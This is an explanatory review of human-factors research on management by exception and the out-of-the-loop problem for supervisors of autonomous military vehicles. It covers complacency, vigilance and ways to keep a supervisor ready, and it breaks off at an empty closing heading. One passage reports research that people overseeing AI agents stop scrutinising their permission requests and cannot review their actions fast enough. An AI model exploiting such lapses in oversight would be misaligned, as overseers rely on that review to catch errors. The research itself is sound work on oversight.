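# Management by exception and the out-of-the-loop problem for supervisors of autonomous military systems

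## What management by exception is and where armed forces use it

Management by exception divides work between an automated system and the person responsible for it, called the supervisor. The system acts on its own, and the supervisor steps in only for an exception, meaning an announced action that should not go ahead or a problem that the system cannot handle. Armed forces use it in air defence and for uncrewed vehicles. Its weakness is that a supervisor who has had nothing to do for hours may have to understand a situation and act on it within seconds. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have known this since the 1970s.

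In a hypothetical case, a supervisor in a control room ashore is responsible for four uncrewed patrol boats. For five hours the boats have followed their routes, steered around fishing vessels and sent nothing that needed a response. She has spent most of the last hour working on a report. Then a tone sounds because boat 3 has classified a fast contact as a possible threat. In twenty seconds the boat will leave its patrol line to intercept the contact unless she stops it. She last looked at boat 3 fifteen minutes ago, and she does not know whether the contact is new, whether it is a harbour pilot's launch, or what lies between it and the boat.

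The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) attributed the spread of such jobs to the automation of the preceding 15 years, which had given operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Exception and consent

The idea began in factory management. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods traced it back more than a century, by way of Frederick Taylor. In 1911 Taylor advised managers to have an assistant go through every report first and mark whatever departed from past averages, for better or worse, so that the manager could grasp the state of the factory in a few minutes. In the mid-1970s engineers applied the same scheme to machines, with a computer as the assistant. The new version lost an advantage of Taylor's, in which the manager was reviewing past results and could put off reading the summary for a few hours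 with little consequence.

Around 2001, *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, by Olson and Wuennenberg, adapted a list of automation modes by the aviation researcher Charles Billings to uncrewed aircraft. In the adapted list, management by consent means that the system works towards goals the operator has given it but takes no action until the operator approves. Under management by exception, the system can perform every action the task requires and does so unless the operator intervenes, so it will act even if the operator does nothing.

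Olson and Wuennenberg illustrate the difference with an aircraft on a collision course. Under management by consent, the aircraft proposes a manoeuvre and waits, so the designer has to give the operator enough information and time to judge the proposal, which is hard when a collision is close. Under management by exception, the aircraft begins the manoeuvre without waiting, and the operator can countermand it. But Olson and Wuennenberg think this may be harder for the operator, who has to recognise what the aircraft is doing, work out why, and have some means of stopping it.

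Both arrangements are on a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a later version, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the system does |
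| --- | --- |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the human |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human as necessary |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto an action, then carries it out |
| 5 | Suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
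| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Gives no help: the human decides and does everything |

Management by consent is level 5 on the scale, and management by exception with a veto is level 6. The limited time at level 6 is the veto window, which is twenty seconds for boat 3. Olson and Wuennenberg use "management by exception" more loosely, to include the aircraft that starts its manoeuvre and can then be countermanded, which is level 7. A vehicle can also operate at different levels for different functions. For example, an aircraft may report its position automatically but leave collision avoidance entirely to a human.

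In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested four levels of automated decision support in a simulation where each participant managed four uncrewed aircraft and had limited time to destroy a list of targets. Management by exception was the highest level of automation, and it gave the best performance on several measures. It also led to more cases of the most serious error in the experiment, in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target by mistake. One laboratory study cannot show how often this would happen in the field, but the pattern is what one would expect when actions proceed by default, since bad actions no longer wait for approval either.

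### Two arrangements under one name

In the systems described so far, the exception is an action that the system announces and a human can veto. Much of the literature instead uses "management by exception" to mean that the system works silently until it meets a problem it can't handle, and then a human takes over. The terms "veto form" and "backup form" will distinguish the two here.

Suppose that, later in the same shift, boat 1 reports that its satellite position and its radar no longer agree and that it cannot determine which is right. With no proposal to veto, the supervisor has to find out what is wrong, think of a remedy and carry it out, perhaps by steering the boat herself. She needs working controls to do this. With boat 3, she only had to answer a yes-or-no question about one action. For that she needed to know the evidence behind the classification and the consequences of saying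 no, but not how to steer the boat.

A designer chose boat 3's twenty-second deadline and could have chosen forty seconds, whereas boat 1's deadline depends on its distance from the nearest rocks, which nobody chose. If the supervisor misses the alert, boat 3 carries out an action that may well be correct, but boat 1 continues with a fault it has already reported it cannot fix, unless its designers gave it a fallback state (a safer condition, such as stopping, in which it waits for a human).

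Dekker and Woods studied the backup form in air traffic control. Planners at the time wanted pilots to choose their own routes and controllers to intervene only when something went wrong. To see what that would involve, the researchers showed four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a radar picture of this future airspace and introduced a failure. One aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, close to a crossing stream of rush-hour traffic.

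The group considered the options from the most drastic to the mildest. One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once. Another objected that "all of a sudden I'm in control over all those aircraft". Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance would have given the controllers more messages than they could handle. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace, which some thought more dangerous than doing nothing. A general warning was of little use because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally, one member of the group asked whether they had to do anything at all.

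Dekker and Woods conclude that the supervisor is in a double bind. Early on there is too little evidence to justify taking back control, and by the time there is enough, it may be too late to do much. The study is a small basis for a general claim, since it had six participants who worked from a static picture and were new to the rules they were applying. But their conditions were easier than those of a lone supervisor with a minute to decide. They had several experts in the room and no hard time limit, and still did not agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to take over or how much authority to take from each.

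The same work distinguishes anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from normal in the process itself, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An exception, in the strict sense that Dekker and Woods propose, is a judgment that whoever is in charge of the process is not dealing with the anomaly well, or soon will not be. A boat that steers around a fishing vessel has handled an anomaly, and its supervisor has no reason to step in. Alerts based on sensors and thresholds can pick up many anomalies, but it is much harder to compute whether the boat is handling them well, and often only the supervisor can judge that.

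The ten-level scale does not capture the backup form well. Such a system runs at level 7 or above for hours, then drops its supervisor to somewhere near level 1 when it reaches its limits. This drop causes the trouble, and the scale does not include it. In a related criticism, Dekker and Woods note that the list does not specify how a person should decide when to move from one level to another.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

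When the tone sounds, the supervisor of the boats lacks situation awareness. The usual account of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s and 1990s, has three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts, such as that there is a contact and it is moving fast. The second is understanding what they mean, in this case that the contact is heading for the harbour entrance at the hour when pilots go out to meet ships. The third is projecting what will happen next, for instance that the contact will pass well clear of everything if the boat leaves it alone. An alert can convey the first level in a line of text, but it helps much less with the other two, which the supervisor needs to decide whether to veto.

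The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been supervising automation are less able to notice when it fails and take over. They typically take longer to intervene than people who had been controlling the system by hand, and may intervene wrongly or not at all.

Whatever causes operators to lose awareness of the system's state, they are slow to take back control because they must first recover that awareness, as van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) point out in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*. Their example is a large oil platform whose positioning system has begun to drive it off station towards another platform, a situation in which operators often do not have the extra time. In the simulation with four aircraft, Mitchell and colleagues also found that the participants' lack of situation awareness accounted for the largest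 part of the time that the aircraft spent waiting for a human.

### Why armed forces accept the arrangement

One reason is a shortage of people. In 2005 the largest and most complex uncrewed combat aircraft needed several operators each, and planners wanted each operator to control several aircraft. Chen and colleagues expected battles with hundreds of uncrewed vehicles and thought it desirable for one operator to supervise several of them. Requiring consent for each action works badly with so many vehicles. Suppose each of four boats asks for approval every two minutes, and a considered answer takes twenty seconds. The supervisor then spends forty seconds of every minute answering. Eight boats would require eighty seconds of answers every minute. If the boats instead announce their actions and she can veto them, she saves time only by letting most announcements pass without the scrutiny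 she would have given a request.

Armed forces also use management by exception for speed, and air defence is the standard example. Mitchell and colleagues describe the air warfare coordinator on a naval ship, who identifies unknown aircraft, tracks those already identified, sends warnings and orders defensive launches. If the work piles up, friendly aircraft may get their orders too late to stop an attack. A system that acts without waiting for the coordinator avoids that delay. But an overloaded coordinator may also fail to call a weapon off a commercial airliner in time, and automatic action makes this risk worse because management by exception leaves calling weapons off to the human.

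Management by exception also helps when communication links are poor. Sheridan and Verplank were concerned with underwater vehicles, whose signals arrive late and noisy, and a vehicle that needs only occasional instructions can manage with such a connection. In war, an enemy may also jam the link. A vehicle that must ask permission then has to wait until the jamming ends, while one managed by exception can carry on. But the supervisor's veto travels over the same link. If boat 3's announcement never reaches the control room, or the supervisor's refusal never reaches boat 3, the boat receives no objection, just as if she had agreed. Unless its designers require it to confirm that the link is working before it acts, jamming makes the boat fully autonomous.

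These reasons matter to different degrees in different systems. The American Patriot air-defence missile system and the Phalanx gun, which many warships carry against incoming missiles, have automatic modes that can engage a target without a separate human order for each shot. For these systems, the reason is speed. Among uncrewed aircraft, Olson and Wuennenberg contrast the Predator, which a remote pilot flew with stick and rudder, with the much more autonomous Global Hawk, which offered only limited manual control. An operator who wanted to intervene in a Global Hawk mostly had to give it new instructions under time pressure. For groups of drones, the main reason is numbers, since no force could find a pilot for each drone in a large swarm.

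### The steps of a takeover

A takeover is the transfer of control from the system to the human. It runs from the alert until the human's commands take effect, and detection has to come before it. In the case of boat 1 the whole sequence looks like this:

1. Detect. The boat's software registers that its two position readings disagree. If it does not, the failure is silent, and only the supervisor can discover it.
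2. Alert. The boat sends a message and the control room sounds a tone.
3. Notice. The supervisor turns from her report and sees which boat is in trouble.
4. Rebuild awareness. She finds out where the boat probably is, which reading to believe and what is nearby.
5. Decide. She chooses between stopping the boat, sending it back along its track and steering it herself.
6. Act. She finds the right control and enters the command.
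7. Take effect. The command crosses the link and the boat responds.

All seven steps use up the same limited time, which starts when the readings first diverge, before anyone ashore has heard a tone. For boat 3, deciding and acting may take only one button press, but the supervisor must first rebuild her awareness to know whether to press it. The last step is easy to forget at a desk. After she enters a command, a boat at speed still needs room to stop, and it keeps heading for the rocks until it has slowed down.

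## Why supervisors lose track of an automated system

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem. It deals mainly with industrial process plants and argues that designers leave people the tasks for which automation prepares them worst. A designer who distrusts human operators automates everything that can be automated and leaves the operators the rest. In practice, they have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

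Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. But people who have only been watching are out of practice and know less about the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas the supervisor of boat 3 has twenty seconds. When the manual operators took control, they had in mind the predictions and decisions they had already made from the raw readings, rather than the readings themselves.

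Checking the computer's decisions is no easier, and Bainbridge calls it an impossible task. The computer has the job because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so nobody can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant's owners automated the decisions because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why an operator's judgment should be good enough to overrule them.

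Her paper is an argument with little data. Experimenters tested parts of it over the following decades, and the causes they studied fall into four groups: passive watching, complacency, missing feedback and loss of skill. Boredom and long hours on watch make all of them worse.

### Passive watching

In 1995, Endsley, who developed the three-level account of situation awareness, and a colleague tested the effect of watching an automated system. Students did a car-navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. The experiment compared five levels of control, from the participant deciding alone to the system deciding alone. The three levels in between were advice from the system, management by consent and management by exception.

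Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had been relying on automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. These effects were worst under full automation and smaller for participants who had kept some part in the decision.

The awareness scores suggest why. Participants who had worked with automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, but they were worse at explaining what those facts meant for their goal. They had evidently been looking at the information, they had no second task to distract them, and the level of automation made no clear difference to the workload they reported. Endsley concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route must weigh the facts against each other, whereas someone who watches a program choose can read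 the same facts without putting them together. A supervisor can therefore watch the screen and still lose track of the situation. Endsley reached this explanation by elimination, from students in a laboratory, and other causes may matter more on a real watch.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested which parts of a task matter most. They divided a simulated control task into four functions (monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) and gave different combinations to the computer and to 30 participants. Having the computer carry out the chosen option helped performance most while the automation worked, but when it failed, participants who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and raised situation awareness,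 but improved performance only slightly. Having the human and the computer generate options together was worse than leaving it to either one.

These results do not fit neatly with the idea that people lose awareness because they stop making decisions. Participants who still had to carry out each action may have stayed involved enough in the task to keep track of the decisions. A supervisor who manages by exception gives up both selecting actions and carrying them out.

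The simulation in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) was closer to the military case. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Participants responded faster when monitoring under this arrangement than under full automation. The paper recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release, and it bases this on measured performance, not on legal or ethical arguments.

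### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. In the standard experiment on it, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), details the procedure for the same design, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

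Participants had to manually keep a target centred with a joystick and move fuel between tanks while an automated routine monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved and press a key. Participants knew to expect these silent failures because the experimenters had told them that the routine was not completely reliable.

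For half of the participants, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or only 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9. In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the routine's misses they detected. In every later block, the group with constant reliability detected significantly fewer. By the fifth block, the group with varying reliability was detecting more than 80% of the misses, while the other group's detection rate stayed low.

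People can check an automated system too little even when it performs poorly. Participants whose routine always caught 14 malfunctions every ten minutes did no better or worse than those whose routine always caught 9, although the second group had seven missed malfunctions to find in that time. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of a system and stop revising it if the system's behaviour stays the same. In the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. Participants used to constant reliability improved, but they never caught up with those whose routine had varied in reliability.

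Parasuraman and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, with very good detection whether or not reliability varied. So this kind of complacency depends on having something else to do, as the supervisor of the boats did when she was writing her report. The instructions in the main experiment told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, so some neglect of the gauges was reasonable, but seven misses every ten minutes was too many.

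Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Real systems also fail far less often than the routine in the experiment. People tend to miss an automated system's first failure and do better on later ones, so experiments with several failures in one session probably overstate how alert supervisors would be to a single failure after months of reliable service.

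### Missing feedback

A supervisor who does check may find nothing wrong, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. Suppose boat 2 has a damaged rudder that pulls it to the left. A human at the wheel would feel the constant need to steer right. The autopilot makes the same correction without reporting it, so the track on the supervisor's map stays straight. The problem grows for an hour before the rudder reaches its limit and the boat swings off course. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual corrections of this kind and fail obviously.

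A supervisor ashore also can't hear the engine labour or feel the hull hit the waves, so she knows only what the designers chose to measure and send. The display may also depend on the part that has failed. If boat 1's satellite position and radar disagree, and the software places the boat's symbol by satellite, her map shows a precise position that may be false. Bainbridge discusses a related proposal for process plants, which is to wire the main instruments directly and keep computer-generated displays for the details.

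Object-recognition software can become less reliable without any part failing. It may classify contacts well in clear weather and gradually worse in haze, while every indicator stays normal. Tan et al. call this silent reliability degradation. Operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors, some of them due to chance, while they carry on with the task. A supervisor who sees one fishing boat mislabelled cannot easily tell whether it is an ordinary mistake or an early sign that the software is getting worse.

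Requiring operators to check the readings does not necessarily help. Plants used to make operators write them in a log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Loss of skill

Situation awareness can fall within a single watch, but skill fades over a longer time. Bainbridge describes how an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like the novice. Such an operator also can't tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control.

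Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Much of what an operator knows about a process comes from trying things and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation could not have those skills. The same could happen with uncrewed boats. The first supervisors may be sailors who have handled boats in bad weather, but later ones may only have directed boats by clicking on a map.

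Her evidence here comes from comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, not from following anyone's decline over time. A short period of automation seems to do little harm to manual skill. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants alternate ten minutes of manual control with ten minutes in which the computer did one of three tasks. They found no lasting drop in performance when participants took the task back. However, participants had not watched the automated task closely. Asked to report small irregularities in it, they reported only half of them in the joystick task and a quarter in the fuel task.

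Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. This is awkward for anyone who buys automation to save on staff. She also describes a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual, which she takes as a sign of how much their skill mattered to them.

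### Whether more automation makes takeover worse

If these causes are real, the more a system does, the worse people should perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in 2013 with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The meta-analysis covered 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

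The analysts ranked the conditions in each study by how much the system did, ranked the results too, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the result rises at every step up in automation, −1 if it falls at every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau as automation increases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
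| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants report | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three averages differed significantly from zero, and the last narrowly missed significance. They measure how consistently a result rises or falls, not by how much, so a tau of −0.34 could correspond to a delay of half a second or half a minute.

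The analysts also distinguished automation that only collects and interprets information from automation that selects an action. In the six studies that compared systems of both kinds, the benefit in normal operation was stronger (+0.68) and the harm after a breakdown much stronger (−0.90). They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. Management by exception is of the second kind by definition, and management by consent is to some extent, because there too the system selects the action.

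The −0.90 figure deserves less confidence than it usually gets. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1, so the most quoted finding about the boundary is an average of two experiments. Fourteen of the 18 studies used students as participants. Of the other four, only an air traffic control experiment with professional controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation.

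Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had this weakness in mind. They had already questioned the value of such models for complex workplaces in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) then reported their experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the models predicted it would fall. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

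Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant stuck while the computer support kept working, and good support naturally helps a crew deal with a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself stops or gives wrong advice. Second, in the awareness test, crews had to say which readings were important, but an operator in trouble needs to know what the readings are. Third, the experiment did not measure performance in normal operation. Fourth, with eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real effect. Fifth, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning had given this little weight. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning disputed each point and maintained that nobody had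 shown the effect in complex work.

The objection about the valve is a good criticism of the experiment, but in the field it is harder to separate the plant from the automation. Automation that works exactly as designed can still cause a disaster if a sensor gives it a false reading, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boat 1 has this kind of problem, since its steering software is sound but its information may be wrong.

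Accident records suggest that professionals lose awareness too. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Valerie Gawron listed in 2019, 58% involved out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. Such lists rarely include flights on which the crew recovered without trouble, so they can't show how often that happens. Overall, the evidence that people lose awareness when they only watch is reasonably good. There is much less evidence on how steeply the loss grows as automation increases, and for trained crews that question is open.

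### The automation conundrum

In 2017 Endsley called the general problem the automation conundrum. As designers add automation and make it more dependable, the people overseeing it become less likely to have the information they need, and less able to take over, in the rare cases when it fails.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a patrol boat's software fails dangerously on 10 watches in every 1,000, and the supervisor rescues the boat 8 times out of 10. That leaves 2 accidents per 1,000 watches. The manufacturer then improves the software so that it fails on only 1 watch in 1,000, but the supervisor, who now hardly ever sees a failure, rescues the boat only 3 times out of 10. There are now 0.7 accidents per 1,000 watches, so the improvement was worth making. But a planner who assumed the old rescue rate would have predicted 0.2, less than a third of the actual figure.

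Researchers have begun to apply the argument to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing such agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. It cites evidence that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Many agents ask permission before they act, which is management by consent, but users who receive one request after another stop reading them closely. The agents also produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can review them, which is the impossible task Bainbridge described.

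Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi wrote a position paper and did not run an experiment. Some of their evidence is users' own accounts, and some comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. A direct test would follow Endsley's 1995 design by giving people agents with different degrees of autonomy, making the agents fail, and measuring how long people take to understand the situation and correct it. Programmers can usually stop an agent and read for as long as they like, so a good result for them might not apply to someone who has twenty seconds to veto an action.

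## Long periods with little to do, and ways to keep the supervisor ready

Most of a supervisor's watch passes without an exception, and having too little to do is itself a hazard. Gao's *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* examines this hazard in jobs where a person has hardly any work but must stay because of regulations or the automation's limits.

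Boredom is familiar to crews of uncrewed aircraft. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who in 2009 described most of the job as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out". That same year, a Northwest Airlines crew flew 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis.

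### Why attention falls on a quiet watch

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, when the air force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported when, on rare occasions, it jumped two steps at once. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

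Psychologists still disagree about why people become less attentive during long, quiet watches. One explanation is that boredom makes them less alert and lets their minds wander, so a supervisor may look at the map while thinking about something else. Joel Warm and his colleagues argued instead that watching for a rare signal is hard work, because the watcher has to keep her attention fixed with no help from the task and uses it up faster than it recovers. They pointed out that people rate such tasks as demanding and are stressed by the end. Supervisors would need rest if Warm was right, but more to do if the cause is boredom.

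In *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002), Young and Stanton proposed that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. They had people drive a simulator with varying amounts of automation and answer questions in a corner of the screen whenever they had time to spare. The more the car did for the drivers, the fewer correct answers they gave for each second they spent looking at the questions. Young and Stanton concluded that these drivers had less attention in total. This would explain why an idle supervisor might struggle with an alert that a moderately busy one would handle easily. But the measure is indirect, since a driver with spare time may simply take longer over each question.

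Researchers also disagree about whether the decrement comes from monitoring itself or from how experimenters set it up. In 2013 Peter Hancock blamed laboratory conditions, in which people watch dull displays they have no reason to care about and no power to change. Warm's group thought automation pushes people into passive monitoring however good the display is. Displays clearly matter to some extent, because performance varies with how noticeable the signals are. Real workers can usually get up, talk or take a break, so laboratory results may overstate the decline. But a better display mainly helps the supervisor once there is something to see, and it doesn't give her anything to decide during the hours before that.

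### Four hours with simulated vehicles

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied people during a long, quiet watch. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail. Thirty-nine people took part, three at a time, in a mock control room, but software failures left usable data for 30. They were 19 to 32 years old, and 43% had military experience.

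Each participant supervised a boat, a small aeroplane and two helicopters, one of them armed. The vehicles searched a map for hidden targets while software planned their routes. Participants identified the targets, answered occasional messages from a command centre and considered a new plan from the software every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Only one target appeared in each of the four hours. The armed helicopter needed approval to fire, so its weapons were under management by consent, but the long gaps between inputs were like those in management by exception.

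Distractions in the room included a second monitor with internet access, magazines, food, phones and the other two participants. Researchers coded video of every session and found that, on average, participants gave the task their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22%, and paid no attention to the interface for the remaining 44%. The most distracted participant spent 79% of the session that way and the least distracted 7%. Full attention fell from the first hour to the second and again in the third, then levelled off. Participants knew they were being filmed, and the best performer would win a $250 gift card, so they may have tried harder than they would on an ordinary shift.

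The participants also made work for themselves. The task required just under 2% of their time, but they were busy for about 11% of it, mostly because they ordered extra searches and asked for extra plans. The three groups were about equally busy, although one received new plans three times as often as another.

The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience who did not play video games. She gave the task her full attention for 75% of the time. The runner-up, a 28-year-old man with military experience, spent about two hours in a political argument with his back to the screen, but turned to look at it about 42 times an hour. Mastracchio and colleagues report that he was distracted for almost a third of the experiment (Hart says 37%) but did only 1% worse than the winner. Each time he turned to the screen, the woman he was arguing with looked at her own laptop, and she was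 not among the top performers.

Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently, and note that four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. This is encouraging, but the study scored response time as a share of the time a target was available, which could be hours, so a one-minute delay barely affected the score. A veto window is much shorter. The runner-up looked forty-two times an hour, or about once every 86 seconds. If his looks had been evenly spaced, a twenty-second window that opened silently would have closed before his next look about three times out of four. If a tone had sounded, he would have turned round at once, and his picture of the situation would have been at most a minute and a half old, compared with fifteen minutes for the supervisor of boat 3.

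According to the article's abstract, reaction times to events "generally decreased across the 4 h". Literally, this means people responded faster as the session went on, perhaps because they were getting used to the interface. But the same sentence uses "decreased" for their ability to keep their attention on the task, so the word may loosely mean that performance got worse. The phrase is too ambiguous to support a claim that boredom slowed people down.

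Hart reports that participants with more required work reacted more slowly to messages and search requests, even though none of them had much to do. She reads this as a sign of shrinking attentional capacity. However, her measure of required work includes the time each person spent on each task, so a slower person would tend to score higher even with the same tasks.

Hart more usefully compares these results with an earlier experiment on the same simulator, in which sessions lasted ten minutes and people were busy for 30 to 70% of the time. The quiet four-hour sessions produced both better and worse scores than the busy ones. More than a third of the participants in the quiet sessions destroyed every hostile target, while five destroyed none. Hart concludes that low workload does not necessarily harm performance. This is true of the average, but a commander who has to rely on whoever is on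 watch will worry more about the five who destroyed no targets.

### Prompts to look at the screen

If looking at the interface often helped the runner-up keep track of his vehicles, automatic reminders to look might help other supervisors. In 2012 Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested this with nine MIT students, who each completed two four-hour sessions on different days. In one session, the students occasionally heard a doorbell-like chime in their headphones, more often in some periods than in others. The chime was only a prompt to look at the interface and did not signal any event.

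The chimes made no significant difference to attention or performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants found the chimes confusing because they were already using the interface and didn't understand why it was alerting them. This group was much more attentive than the 2010 group. They paid full attention 64% of the time and were distracted only 12% of the time, so there was little for the chimes to improve.

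The possible exception was the most distracted student, the only one whose attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them, but his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first. The claim that prompts help distracted operators therefore depends on one person and on comparing his scores with other people's. Mkrtchyan and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need a group of people who find it hard to keep their attention on a task.

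Prompts are cheap to build, but a supervisor who hears many sounds that mean nothing may respond more slowly to a real alarm. Prompts would probably do less harm if they sounded unlike any alarm and played only when she had not looked at the display for some time.

### Giving work back to the supervisor

A chime alerts the supervisor but gives them nothing to do. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried giving people back part of the job. Participants spent three half-hour sessions on a task like the one in the complacency experiments. For the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the automated routine's misses. Some participants then watched the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the routine took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its misses than participants who had not been given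 the task back.

The researchers tried two versions, and both worked. In one, every participant got the gauges back at the same point, and in the other only those who had been detecting too few misses did. Adjusting the division of work to the person's state is called adaptive automation. Hart recommends research on using it during quiet watches, with the system giving the operator more tasks when workload falls too low.

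Manually monitoring gauges is safer than manually steering a boat, though. A supervisor who steers each of four boats for ten minutes in every ninety spends 40 of those minutes steering, and she gives the other three boats less attention while she steers one. Each takeover is also another chance for error. Giving her one part of the job might be enough, such as classifying the next few contacts before the software shows its answer, because she would then have to work out what the facts mean without touching the controls.

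Another possibility is to give the supervisor unrelated work. Cummings and her co-authors reviewed research in *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016). According to Ricciardi, in *Boredom makes me nervous*, they stressed that people need other activities to stay alert during boring tasks. But other work also takes the supervisor's eyes off the display, as it did in the complacency experiments of the 1990s. Those experiments did not involve four hours of near-idleness, so some other activity may still be better than none on a long watch. It should be easy to put down and not completely absorbing.

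Extra work inside the system also has side effects. In Hart's data, participants who interacted more with the software found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less reliably, because the planner tracked best when left alone. Each additional percentage point of time spent busy was associated with a drop of about 0.6 percentage points in tracking. The busier participants also answered the command centre's questions about the mission less accurately. A secondary task should therefore keep the supervisor informed about the vehicles without interfering with them. For example, every twenty minutes she could write down where she expects each nearby contact to be in ten minutes, and then check. None of these experiments tested such a task, and Hart's participants chose their own distractions, so we can only guess how much it would help.

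Adaptive automation also needs a way to detect when it should step in. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy could count the faults each person missed because they had planted the faults themselves. On a real watch under management by exception, a supervisor with nothing to veto gives the system no input, so the lack of input doesn't show whether the supervisor is attentive or asleep.

### Estimating awareness from physiological signals

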